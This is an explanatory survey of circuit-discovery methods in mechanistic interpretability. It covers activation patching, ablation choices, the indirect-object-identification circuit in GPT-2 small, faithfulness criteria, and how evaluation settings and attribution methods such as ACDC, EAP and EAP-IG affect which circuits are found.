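# Comparing circuit-discovery methods on the same behaviour: minimality, reliability and identifiability

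## What a circuit is and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. One of its main activities is circuit discovery, in which researchers pick a single behaviour, such as completing one kind of sentence correctly, and look for the small part of the network, called a circuit, that produces it. In language models, they first searched by hand, one component at a time, and since 2023 they have also built algorithms that search automatically. Different algorithms often return different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model, and a single algorithm can return different circuits when it runs on two samples of the same task. Understanding these differences requires knowing what a circuit consists of and what it takes for one to pass a test.

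### The network as a graph

Almost all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one long vector of numbers for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this vector the residual stream and described the other components by what they do to it. Attention heads copy information from one token's vector to another's. MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons) transform each token's vector separately. Both read from the stream and add their output back into it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ computes

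$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as the previous layer left it and $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads. After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next.

Since every component only adds to the residual stream, a head in layer 9 can still read what a head in layer 2 wrote, unless something in between cancels it. Elhage and colleagues showed that multiplying out the weights between any two layers gives the "virtual weights" that connect them. This justifies drawing the network as a graph. The units of the graph are the attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each unit to every later unit that can read its output. Some researchers choose smaller units, such as single neurons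 or learned features.

The number of edges in the graph grows quickly with model size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses Pythia, a family of open language models. The smallest model in the paper has 48 heads and 6 MLP blocks, which gives 1,324 edges, while a model with 384 heads and 24 MLP blocks has 80,581. A circuit is a subset of these units and edges that is proposed to produce one behaviour. Even the small graph has about 10<sup>398</sup> subsets of edges, so no method can try them all.

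### One activation patch, step by step

The most widely used test task is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has not been repeated. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task for GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The paper filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. On a single sentence, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

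Researchers use activation patching to find out whether a given head matters for this. It takes three runs of the model. The numbers in the example below are invented.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence above. "Mary" gets a logit of 16 and "John" 12, a difference of +4.
2. In the counterfactual run, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". One word has changed, and with it the right answer. "Mary" now gets 12 and "John" 16, so the same difference, Mary minus John, is −4. The experimenter stores the activations of this run.
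3. In the patched run, the model reads the clean sentence again, but the experimenter overwrites the output of one head with its stored value from the counterfactual run. All later layers compute as usual on the altered stream. The difference comes out at +2.

The patch has moved the logit difference by 2, a quarter of the distance between the clean and counterfactual results. If patching another head leaves the logit difference at +3.9, that head hardly matters for this comparison. It may still matter for the behaviour, because a patch only reveals units that handle what differs between the two prompts. A head that helps the model predict that some name comes next behaves the same way in both runs, so patching it changes nothing.

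Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference as the measure for such experiments. Units contribute to it roughly linearly, and a unit that raises the logits of both names equally leaves it unchanged. They also stress that the direction of patching matters. Putting a counterfactual activation into the clean run, as above, tests whether the unit is necessary. Putting a clean activation into the counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. If a unit C needs input from both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one of them repairs nothing. If C needs just one of the two, restoring either one works, but corrupting either one alone has no visible effect. An experimenter who corrupts units one at a time will then conclude that neither A nor B matters.

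A patch can also target a single edge, changing what one unit receives from another without changing what the sender passes to other units. Patching tens of thousands of edges one at a time is slow, so many newer methods estimate the effects from gradients.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate every unit outside it, which means replacing each unit's activation with something that lacks the information of interest. Three types of ablation are common. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a set of prompts, and resampling ablation uses the unit's activation on another prompt, as in activation patching.

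Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation. They reasoned that zero is an arbitrary value and that later units may rely on the average activation of earlier ones as a constant. They therefore replaced activations with their means over sentences from the same template but with three unrelated names, none repeated. This removes information about which names occur and whether one is repeated, but keeps information about the grammar.

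The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its workings were known in advance. One of its edges carries useful information only about the positions of tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge, whereas resampling ablation puts back the same positions, so the circuit can leave it out. They argue that the ablation partly defines the task. For example, they recommend zero ablation if the IOI circuit is meant to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if that decision is taken for granted.

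### The published IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking first for the heads that directly affect the output and then for the heads those depend on. They found 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 stands for head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero, and the roles refer to the example sentence.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
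| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the attention of the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
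| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 (much like name movers); 9.7, 10.2, 11.2, 11.9 (less so) | Contribute mainly when the name movers are ablated |

The evidence for the central roles is good. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with ones that pointed to the wrong name, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" now had the higher logit, by nearly as much as "Mary" had before. However, the circuit includes only attention heads. The MLP blocks stayed intact throughout, and ablating all but the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1.

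Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once to check for overlooked copies. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads had started to write "Mary" to the output, and the negative name movers had become less negative. The list of backup heads contains the eight heads outside the other classes whose effect exceeded 2% after the ablation, a cut-off that Wang and colleagues call arbitrary. Only four of them closely resemble ordinary name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one of these, head 10.6, contributes 0.07 directly to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.21 once the name movers are gone.

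Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout, which counts against this guess. The compensation also occurs outside IOI. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads on general text and found it, though imperfect, for many heads in the later layers of several models. Because other heads make up for part of an ablated head's effect, a circuit-discovery method that ablates one unit at a time underrates the name movers. It can also miss the backup heads altogether, since they do little while the name movers are intact.

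### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The backup heads also showed that a circuit can perform well and still leave out part of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three criteria, which later work adopted and modified. In these criteria, $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model, and $F(C)$ is that of the circuit $C$ with everything outside it ablated.

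**Faithfulness** requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. For the IOI circuit it was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's 3.56.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same units are removed from both. For every set $K$ of units in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which is enough for the task. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, but it is not complete, because removing $C_1$ from both leaves the circuit empty while the model can still do the task with $C_2$. Many later papers test only this special case, in which $K$ is the whole circuit. They ablate the circuit and check that the rest of the network, called the complement, fails at the task.

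**Minimality** requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary units. For each unit $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other units such that removing $v$ makes a large difference once $K$ is already gone. The test removes $K$ first because a unit may have backups, in which case removing it alone would change little.

The IOI circuit looked complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched step by step for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes in no recognisable pattern, so it remained unclear what the circuit was missing. Every head passed the minimality test, but even a small effect was enough to pass. Head 9.0 is in the circuit because removing it, after the name movers and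 negative heads have been removed, lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. This kind of test can identify useless units, but it does not establish that no smaller circuit would work, which is a stricter requirement with several formal versions.

Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a 13-head baseline that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few minor ones. The smaller circuit's logit difference was closer to the full model's, within 0.1, so anyone choosing on faithfulness alone would have picked the less complete circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda warn more generally that a circuit without the negative units can seem to recover all of the performance while also missing some of the positive ones. The smaller circuit did worse than the larger one when whole classes of heads were removed, but both failed about equally under the step-by-step search.

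### Three separate questions

When a paper presents "the circuit" for a task, it usually implies three claims that need different evidence: that the circuit reproduces the behaviour, that the same method would find it again on new data, and that no other circuit would have passed the same test.

Faithfulness measures only how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and the score can depend on how the ablation is done. Wang and colleagues tested their published IOI circuit by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit's median score rose from below 100% to well above it.

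Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample, which may change when the analysis is repeated. They found that the effect of ablating the same component varies widely between inputs, even when computed exactly, and that discovery methods amplify this variation. As a result, small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits. Some of these differences may be real rather than noise, since *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits. A method is stable to the extent that it returns similar circuits under such changes. A circuit is reliable if it is stable and also stays faithful on prompts not used to find it.

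More than one circuit can meet the criteria for explaining a behaviour, however much data there is. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every possible circuit. For XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, they found many circuits that reproduced the network's outputs without error. XOR has only four possible inputs, so more data could not have ruled out any of these circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues found signs of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, where repeated searches on a copying task returned different sets of edges that performed the same function.

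A comparison of methods that leaves out one of these questions can easily go wrong. Take again the model with two identical circuits, and suppose three methods look for a small, faithful circuit in it. The first always returns $C_1$, the second always returns $C_2$, and the third returns either, depending on the sample. All three score perfectly on faithfulness, and each returns a circuit that meets the standard, which is too weak to choose between $C_1$ and $C_2$. Yet a stability test would make the third method look defective, and a measure of overlap would suggest that one of the first two is wrong, because their circuits have nothing in common. Testing only for stability is also unsafe, because a method that ignores the data and always returns the same edges is perfectly stable.

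## Fixing the task, the ablation and the circuit size before comparing

Two discovery methods can return different circuits only because researchers ran or tested them under different conditions. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines a task as a distribution of prompts, a rule that gives the right answer to each prompt, and a measure of success. A circuit's score also depends on the type of ablation and on whether the test keeps whole units or single edges. If researchers compare methods at equal circuit size, the result also depends on how they count size. A fair comparison keeps all of these choices fixed, because each can change which circuit scores best.

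### Prompts and counterfactuals

The choice of prompts narrows the behaviour being studied. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, searched for IOI circuits using only sentences that the model completed correctly. For a gender-stereotype task, they kept only sentences that the model got wrong because of its bias, since they wanted to find the components behind the biased answers.

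Under resampling ablation, the counterfactual prompt matters at least as much, because a circuit can leave out any unit that behaves the same way on both prompts. The table shows four possible counterfactuals for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

| Change | Counterfactual prompt | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the other name | "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" | Everything before the last name |
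| Swap the two names throughout | "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" | The second name is the repeated one |
| Replace "Mary" with a random name | "When Dan and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | "John" is the repeated name |
| Replace all the names | "When Dan and David went to the store, Sarah gave an apple to" | Only the rest of the sentence |

If the counterfactual repeats the other name, all activations before the final name are identical in the two runs, because a token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. The IOI circuit's previous token heads act before the final name, at the word after the first "John". Patching them there changes nothing, so a circuit can leave them out.

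If a random name replaces "Mary", a circuit can largely do without the S-inhibition heads instead. These heads turn attention away from the repeated name, which is "John" in both prompts. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe this as a change of task, because the model now has to prefer the right name to a random one rather than produce the right name. Replacing all the names, as Wang and colleagues did, removes both kinds of information, and both groups of heads matter again.

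The counterfactual also sets the bottom of the scale. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(N)-m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full network and $\emptyset$ is the network with everything ablated. Suppose that the full model has a difference of +4 and a circuit reaches +3. If the counterfactual repeats the other name, ablating everything reproduces the counterfactual run, with a difference of −4, and the circuit scores 7/8, or 88%. With three unrelated names, the fully ablated model has no reason to prefer "Mary" or "John", so its difference is close to 0. A circuit that reaches +3 then scores only 75%.

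Mueller and colleagues therefore fixed the counterfactuals for every prompt in their benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) kept the same mapping from prompts to counterfactuals for a competition between discovery methods, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

Different counterfactuals can lead to similar mechanisms. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four counterfactual strategies on a protein language model that had to identify repeated segments. The circuits from one strategy were largely contained in those from the others, and the choice of strategy affected circuit size more than the underlying mechanism. Comparing methods by circuit size would still be unreliable if they used different counterfactuals.

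### How far the settings moved one published score

In 2024 Miller and colleagues described a faithfulness test by six settings:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- at which token positions to ablate
- whether to remove the signal from a clean run or restore it in a counterfactual run
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on its complement

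They listed seven earlier studies, no two of which used the same combination. They then retested the published IOI circuit, which had originally scored 87%.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use resampling instead of mean ablation | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads |
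| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the mean activations from more prompts | Higher |
| Put the repeated name first in the sentence instead of second | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

An invented example with two prompts shows how much the last change can matter. The full model's logit differences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.5. Both pairs average 2.05, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt gives 90% and 500%, which average 295%. On some real IOI prompts, the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent.

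*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* treats such scores as an artefact of the metric when they occur on prompts where the full model's effect is small. It favours dividing the sums, partly because discovery algorithms also sum edge scores over prompts. The artefact does not explain all of the variation that Miller and colleagues saw, since scores for even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to about 50 percentage points.

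The type of ablation can also change how a model fails. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model with mean values, accuracy was roughly 33%, the same as random guessing. With resampling, it was 0%, because the counterfactual prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, which pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

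Mismatched settings had already distorted one comparison of methods. In an earlier study of compiled transformers, none of the three search algorithms fully recovered the reference circuit. The algorithms used or approximated resampling, but the reference circuit was correct only for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues made all three algorithms work on edges and scored them against the correct circuit for resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

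More recent results show the same sensitivity. Bayat Makou and colleagues used resampling to find circuits for a copying task. In the two largest of their five Pythia models, these circuits got 93% and 88% of the answers right when the test also used resampling, but fell close to chance under zero ablation. Mean ablation reduced accuracy less, with scores between 14% and 68% across the five models. Some of this gap is expected, because the search selected circuits that did well under resampling. Mueller and colleagues likewise expected circuits found with counterfactual activations to do best in a test that also uses such activations. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that the ablation used in the test can also change which of several discovered circuits looks preferable.

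### Neurons that matter but carry no answer

Zero ablation is easy to misread because zero is an arbitrary value. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example. In the first of its two studies, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between A and B. Yavuz measured the margin, which is the logit difference between the right and wrong letters, and selected 12 MLP neurons by how much zeroing them reduced it.

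Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers changed it by about 0%. On ten new questions, zeroing the original 12 cut the margin by 24%. By the usual standards, these neurons help the model answer questions about capitals.

Yavuz then replaced the activations of the same 12 neurons with the values they took on other capital questions. The margin moved by about 1% at most, even when the other question had a different correct letter, because these neurons hardly vary from question to question. Their activations had a median magnitude of 2.53 but a median deviation from their average of 0.12, so zeroing typically changes a neuron's activation about twenty times as much as switching questions does. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, and Yavuz found no evidence that this signal contains information about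 the particular question.

A random-neuron control cannot detect this. It uses the same replacement value on different neurons, so it tests whether the selected neurons matter more than others, which they do. Testing whether they carry information about the question requires changing the replacement value in the same neurons, which Yavuz calls a content-matched control. Some groups of neurons pass it. In Yavuz's second study, on two-step questions, replacing their values with values from other questions disrupted the answer.

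The first study is small, with one model, two layers and interventions only at the last token. Replacing activations with values from other capital questions also preserves whatever all such questions share, so the neurons might still distinguish this kind of question from other kinds. Still, a method that ranks units by zero ablation would put these neurons near the top, while a method that resamples from other capital questions would leave them out, even if both worked correctly.

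### Keeping whole units or single edges

Many automated methods return a list of edges, but researchers often test such a circuit by keeping whole units. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level from source-level evaluation. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry activations from the clean prompt, and all other edges carry counterfactual ones. In source-level evaluation, every unit with at least one selected outgoing edge keeps all its outgoing edges. If a head has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit includes one of them, the source-level test keeps all 100.

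They measured the difference on a core of edges that their circuits shared across all test conditions. Depending on the model, the core's accuracy was 51% to 99% at source level and only 12% to 62% at edge level. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest.

The 85 points apply to this core, which is much smaller than a full circuit. The full circuits in the largest model averaged 88% at edge level, so a more permissive test could have added at most 12 points to their average. Source-level evaluation can make an incomplete circuit look complete. In the largest model, the core reached only 12% on its own edges, but keeping all the outputs of the same units raised its score to nearly 100%.

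The bias can also go the other way. The IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues specified by its edges, scored higher under edge ablation. One possible reason is that a logit difference can exceed the full model's if the test cuts edges that reduced it, whereas accuracy cannot exceed 100%. No fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level its authors specified, with edge ablation if it consists of edges and at particular token positions if it names them.

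### Counting the size of a circuit

A circuit of whole heads and a circuit of edges have no obvious common measure of size. Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges. They count a neuron, by which they mean any single dimension of a unit's output, as the corresponding fraction of those edges. The weighted edge count is

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|},$$

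where $N_u$ is the set of neurons in unit $u$ and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. As an example, take a network with 200 edges, in which one head has 10 outgoing edges and an output of 768 dimensions.

| What the circuit keeps of this head | Weighted edge count | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| The whole head | 10 | 5% |
| Three of its edges, with all dimensions | 3 | 1.5% |
| 192 of its dimensions, on all ten edges | 10 × 192/768 = 2.5 | 1.25% |

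All three circuits have a size of one if size is the number of attention heads. Under the weighted count, including a whole node adds a lot to a circuit's size, which Mueller and colleagues give as the likely reason node circuits did poorly on their benchmark.

It also makes early nodes add more to the circuit size than late ones. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 145 outgoing edges: one to the MLP block of its own layer, one to each of the 12 heads and the MLP block in each of the 11 later layers, and one to the final output. A head in the last layer has only two outgoing edges.

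The percentage of edges in a circuit also depends on how the graph is drawn. An attention head reads the residual stream in three ways, as queries, keys and values, and some researchers give each of these inputs its own set of edges. GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges if each head has one input and 32,491 if it has three. A circuit with 1% of the edges therefore has about 116 edges in the first graph and 325 in the second.

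Once the graph and the count are fixed, researchers can compare methods at equal size. Arad and colleagues required circuits at nine size limits, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, so that no team could gain an advantage by choosing a convenient size.

### Token positions

Most automated methods include or exclude an edge for the whole prompt. Haklay and colleagues instead scored each edge separately at every token position, and added edges that carry information to a head from earlier positions. The resulting graph of GPT-2 small has about 593,000 edges on average for IOI sentences, and the number varies with prompt length.

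Counting edges separately at each token position can reverse a comparison of circuit sizes. Suppose one method returns 100 edges without positions and another returns 200 edges at specific positions, for prompts of 15 tokens. The first circuit looks half as large, but it keeps each edge at all 15 positions. Counted by position, it has 1,500 edges, even before including connections between positions.

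Ignoring positions can also change which edges a method selects. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −95 at another totals only 5, so it may drop out even though it matters a lot at both. An edge that scores 10 at each of 15 positions totals 150 and outranks one that scores 100 at a single position.

Haklay and colleagues measured both effects on IOI in GPT-2 small by comparing rankings that allow them with rankings that do not. For each effect, about 17% of the edges in the top 1% differed between the two rankings. When they changed only the sample of prompts, about 4% differed.

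They also tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Position-aware circuits reached similar faithfulness to circuits without positions, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of that reduction comes from the counting method, since each edge in a circuit without positions is counted once for every position.

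Position-aware discovery requires prompts whose positions correspond. To handle sentences of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another count as the same position. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so the researchers split the IOI sentences into two datasets, one for each order of the names. A method that ignores positions could run on both orders at once, but for a fair comparison it must be run on the same split, because the published IOI circuit scores differently on the two datasets.

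## Finding circuits by patching, attribution and learned masks

Once researchers fix the task, the ablation and the measure of size, discovery methods differ only in how they choose edges. The most direct way is to patch every edge on every prompt. With 1,000 prompts and the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, that takes more than 32 million patched runs, each measuring one edge while all the others are intact. Three families of methods avoid this. Greedy search patches edges one at a time and deletes the unimportant ones as it goes. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once. Mask methods train a switch for every edge.

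The first papers in each family date from 2023 and 2024. Attribution is now the most common choice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, to study five language models. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls EAP-IG the current state of the art.

### Greedy search with ACDC

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which automates the backward search that researchers had done by hand.

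1. Start with the full graph, and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. At the output, take the first incoming edge and replace its activation with the value from the counterfactual prompt.
3. Run the model and measure how far its predictions now are from those of the full model.
4. If the distance has grown by less than $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat this for the other incoming edges, then for each earlier unit in turn.

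The usual distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. If $D(H)$ is the divergence between the full model and the current graph $H$, ACDC deletes edge $e$ when

$$D(H \setminus \{e\}) - D(H) < \tau.$$

ACDC needs one forward pass per prompt for every edge it tests, and no backward passes. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, consider this prohibitive for a model such as CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges. ACDC can be precise on small models. On the task of completing a sentence with a later year, it kept 68 edges of GPT-2 small, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

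The typical failure comes from the order in which ACDC tests edges. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either one is enough. ACDC deletes whichever edge it tests first, because the other makes up for it, and then has to keep the remaining one. Conmy and colleagues saw the order change their results in one experiment.

ACDC also tends to miss the negative name mover heads of the IOI circuit. Deleting one raises the logit difference, so a search that selects for a high logit difference tends to remove it. ACDC recovered the negative heads with KL divergence as the measure, but only at very small thresholds.

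### Scoring every edge from one gradient

Attribution patching, an idea of the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, replaces the patched run with an estimate. If a function is nearly a straight line, its slope at one point is enough to predict how much it will change over a given distance. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges and called the method edge attribution patching, or EAP. The score of an edge from unit $u$ to unit $v$ is

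$$s(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v\, m(x),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ in the clean and counterfactual runs, and $\nabla_v\, m(x)$ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt $x$.

For each pair of prompts, EAP runs two forward passes to store the activations and one backward pass to compute the gradients. All edges that leave $u$ share the same activation difference, and all edges that enter $v$ share the same gradient. Scoring each edge then requires only multiplication, so the number of passes does not depend on the number of edges.

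The estimates can be poor. When Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. Even so, EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues suggested running EAP first to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

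However, matching a hand-found circuit is weak evidence of faithfulness. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the units in the hand-found IOI circuit had 0% faithfulness. EAP circuits of about 250 edges also did badly on subject–verb agreement, where the model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. Hanna and colleagues think these circuits lacked one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP block.

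EAP fails if the measure is the KL divergence from the full model. This divergence is at its minimum on the clean prompt, so its gradient is zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

A function with a single bend shows why one gradient can mislead. The function $f(a) = \max(0, a-1)$ is 0 until $a$ reaches 1 and then rises with a slope of 1. If $a$ is 0 in one run and 3 in the other, the true effect of the patch is $f(3) - f(0) = 2$.

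EAP multiplies the change in $a$, which is 3, by the slope in the clean run. If $a$ is 0 in that run, the slope and the score are both 0, so the edge looks useless. If $a$ is 3, the slope is 1 and the score is 3, which is too high. These scores omit signs, which depend only on the direction of the patch. Averaging the slope over the path from 0 to 3 fixes both errors. The slope is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so its average is 2/3 and the score is $3 \times 2/3 = 2$.

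Hanna and colleagues built this idea into EAP and called the result EAP-IG, after integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring the inputs of a network. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts (the vectors with which the model represents the words at its input), run the model on each blend and average the gradients:

$$s(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_v\, m\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x')\right).$$

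$x$ and $x'$ stand for the embeddings of the clean and counterfactual prompts, and $K$ is the number of steps. With $K = 1$ the formula reduces to EAP. Computing it takes $K+1$ forward and $K$ backward passes per pair of prompts. Hanna and colleagues used five steps. Three would have been enough on the tasks they checked, but two gave an unfaithful circuit for predicting later years.

The table applies several averages to the function above, taking $a = 3$ as the clean value.

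| Slope used | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At $a = 3$ only, as in EAP | 1 | 3 |
| Mean of the slopes at $a = 0$ and $a = 3$ | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Mean over five steps ($a$ = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3) | 4/5 | 2.4 |
| Mean over the whole path | 2/3 | 2 |

Hanna and colleagues also test the mean of the two end slopes as a separate method, which they call the clean-corrupted baseline. EAP-IG did better than this baseline on only one of six tasks, subject–verb agreement, so much of its advantage over EAP may come from including gradients away from the clean prompt. Another variant blends the activations inside the network instead of the embeddings. Its circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, but it needs separate passes for each layer, so the compute it requires grows with depth.

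EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, since the gradient is no longer zero on a blended input. But it does not estimate the effects of single patches accurately. Its ranking of edges agreed less with real patching than EAP's did, even though its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. A score can therefore select a good set of edges to keep together even if it doesn't accurately predict the effect of patching any one of them.

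### Weighting each step by conductance

In the example above, $a$ moved evenly from 0 to 3. Inside a network, blending the inputs evenly does not move every activation evenly. An activation may barely change over most of the path and then jump, but EAP-IG still weights the gradient at every step equally.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* corrects this with conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. Divide the path from the counterfactual to the clean input into $K$ steps, and let $a^k$ be the value of one activation after $k$ of them. The two scores for that activation are

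$$s_{\mathrm{IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}(x^k), \qquad s_{\mathrm{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(a^{k+1}-a^k\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}(x^k).$$

Conductance multiplies each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. An edge's score is the sum over all dimensions of its activation.

The paper proves that conductance has additive order preservation and that integrated gradients lack it. This property requires that, when the output is a sum of separate branches, a branch gets a larger absolute score than another if patching it changes the output more. The counterexample for integrated gradients uses two branches and an input $x$ that moves from 0 to 3. The first branch's activation, $y_1$, behaves as follows.

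| Stretch of $x$ | Change in $y_1$ | Slope of the output with respect to $y_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The first branch changes the output by $1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3$. The second branch has $y_2 = x$ and a constant slope of 1/3, so it changes the output by 1 and should rank higher. Integrated gradients multiply the total change in $y_1$, 5/3, by its average slope, 2/3, and get 10/9. For the second branch they get $3 \times 1/3 = 1$, which reverses the order. (The paper prints both scores three times too large, which does not affect the comparison.) The error arises because most of the change in $y_1$ happens where the slope is zero, and an unweighted average ignores this. Conductance gives the true effects, 2/3 and 1. It always does so for a sum of branches, because adding up slope times change along the path gives each branch's total effect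 on the output.

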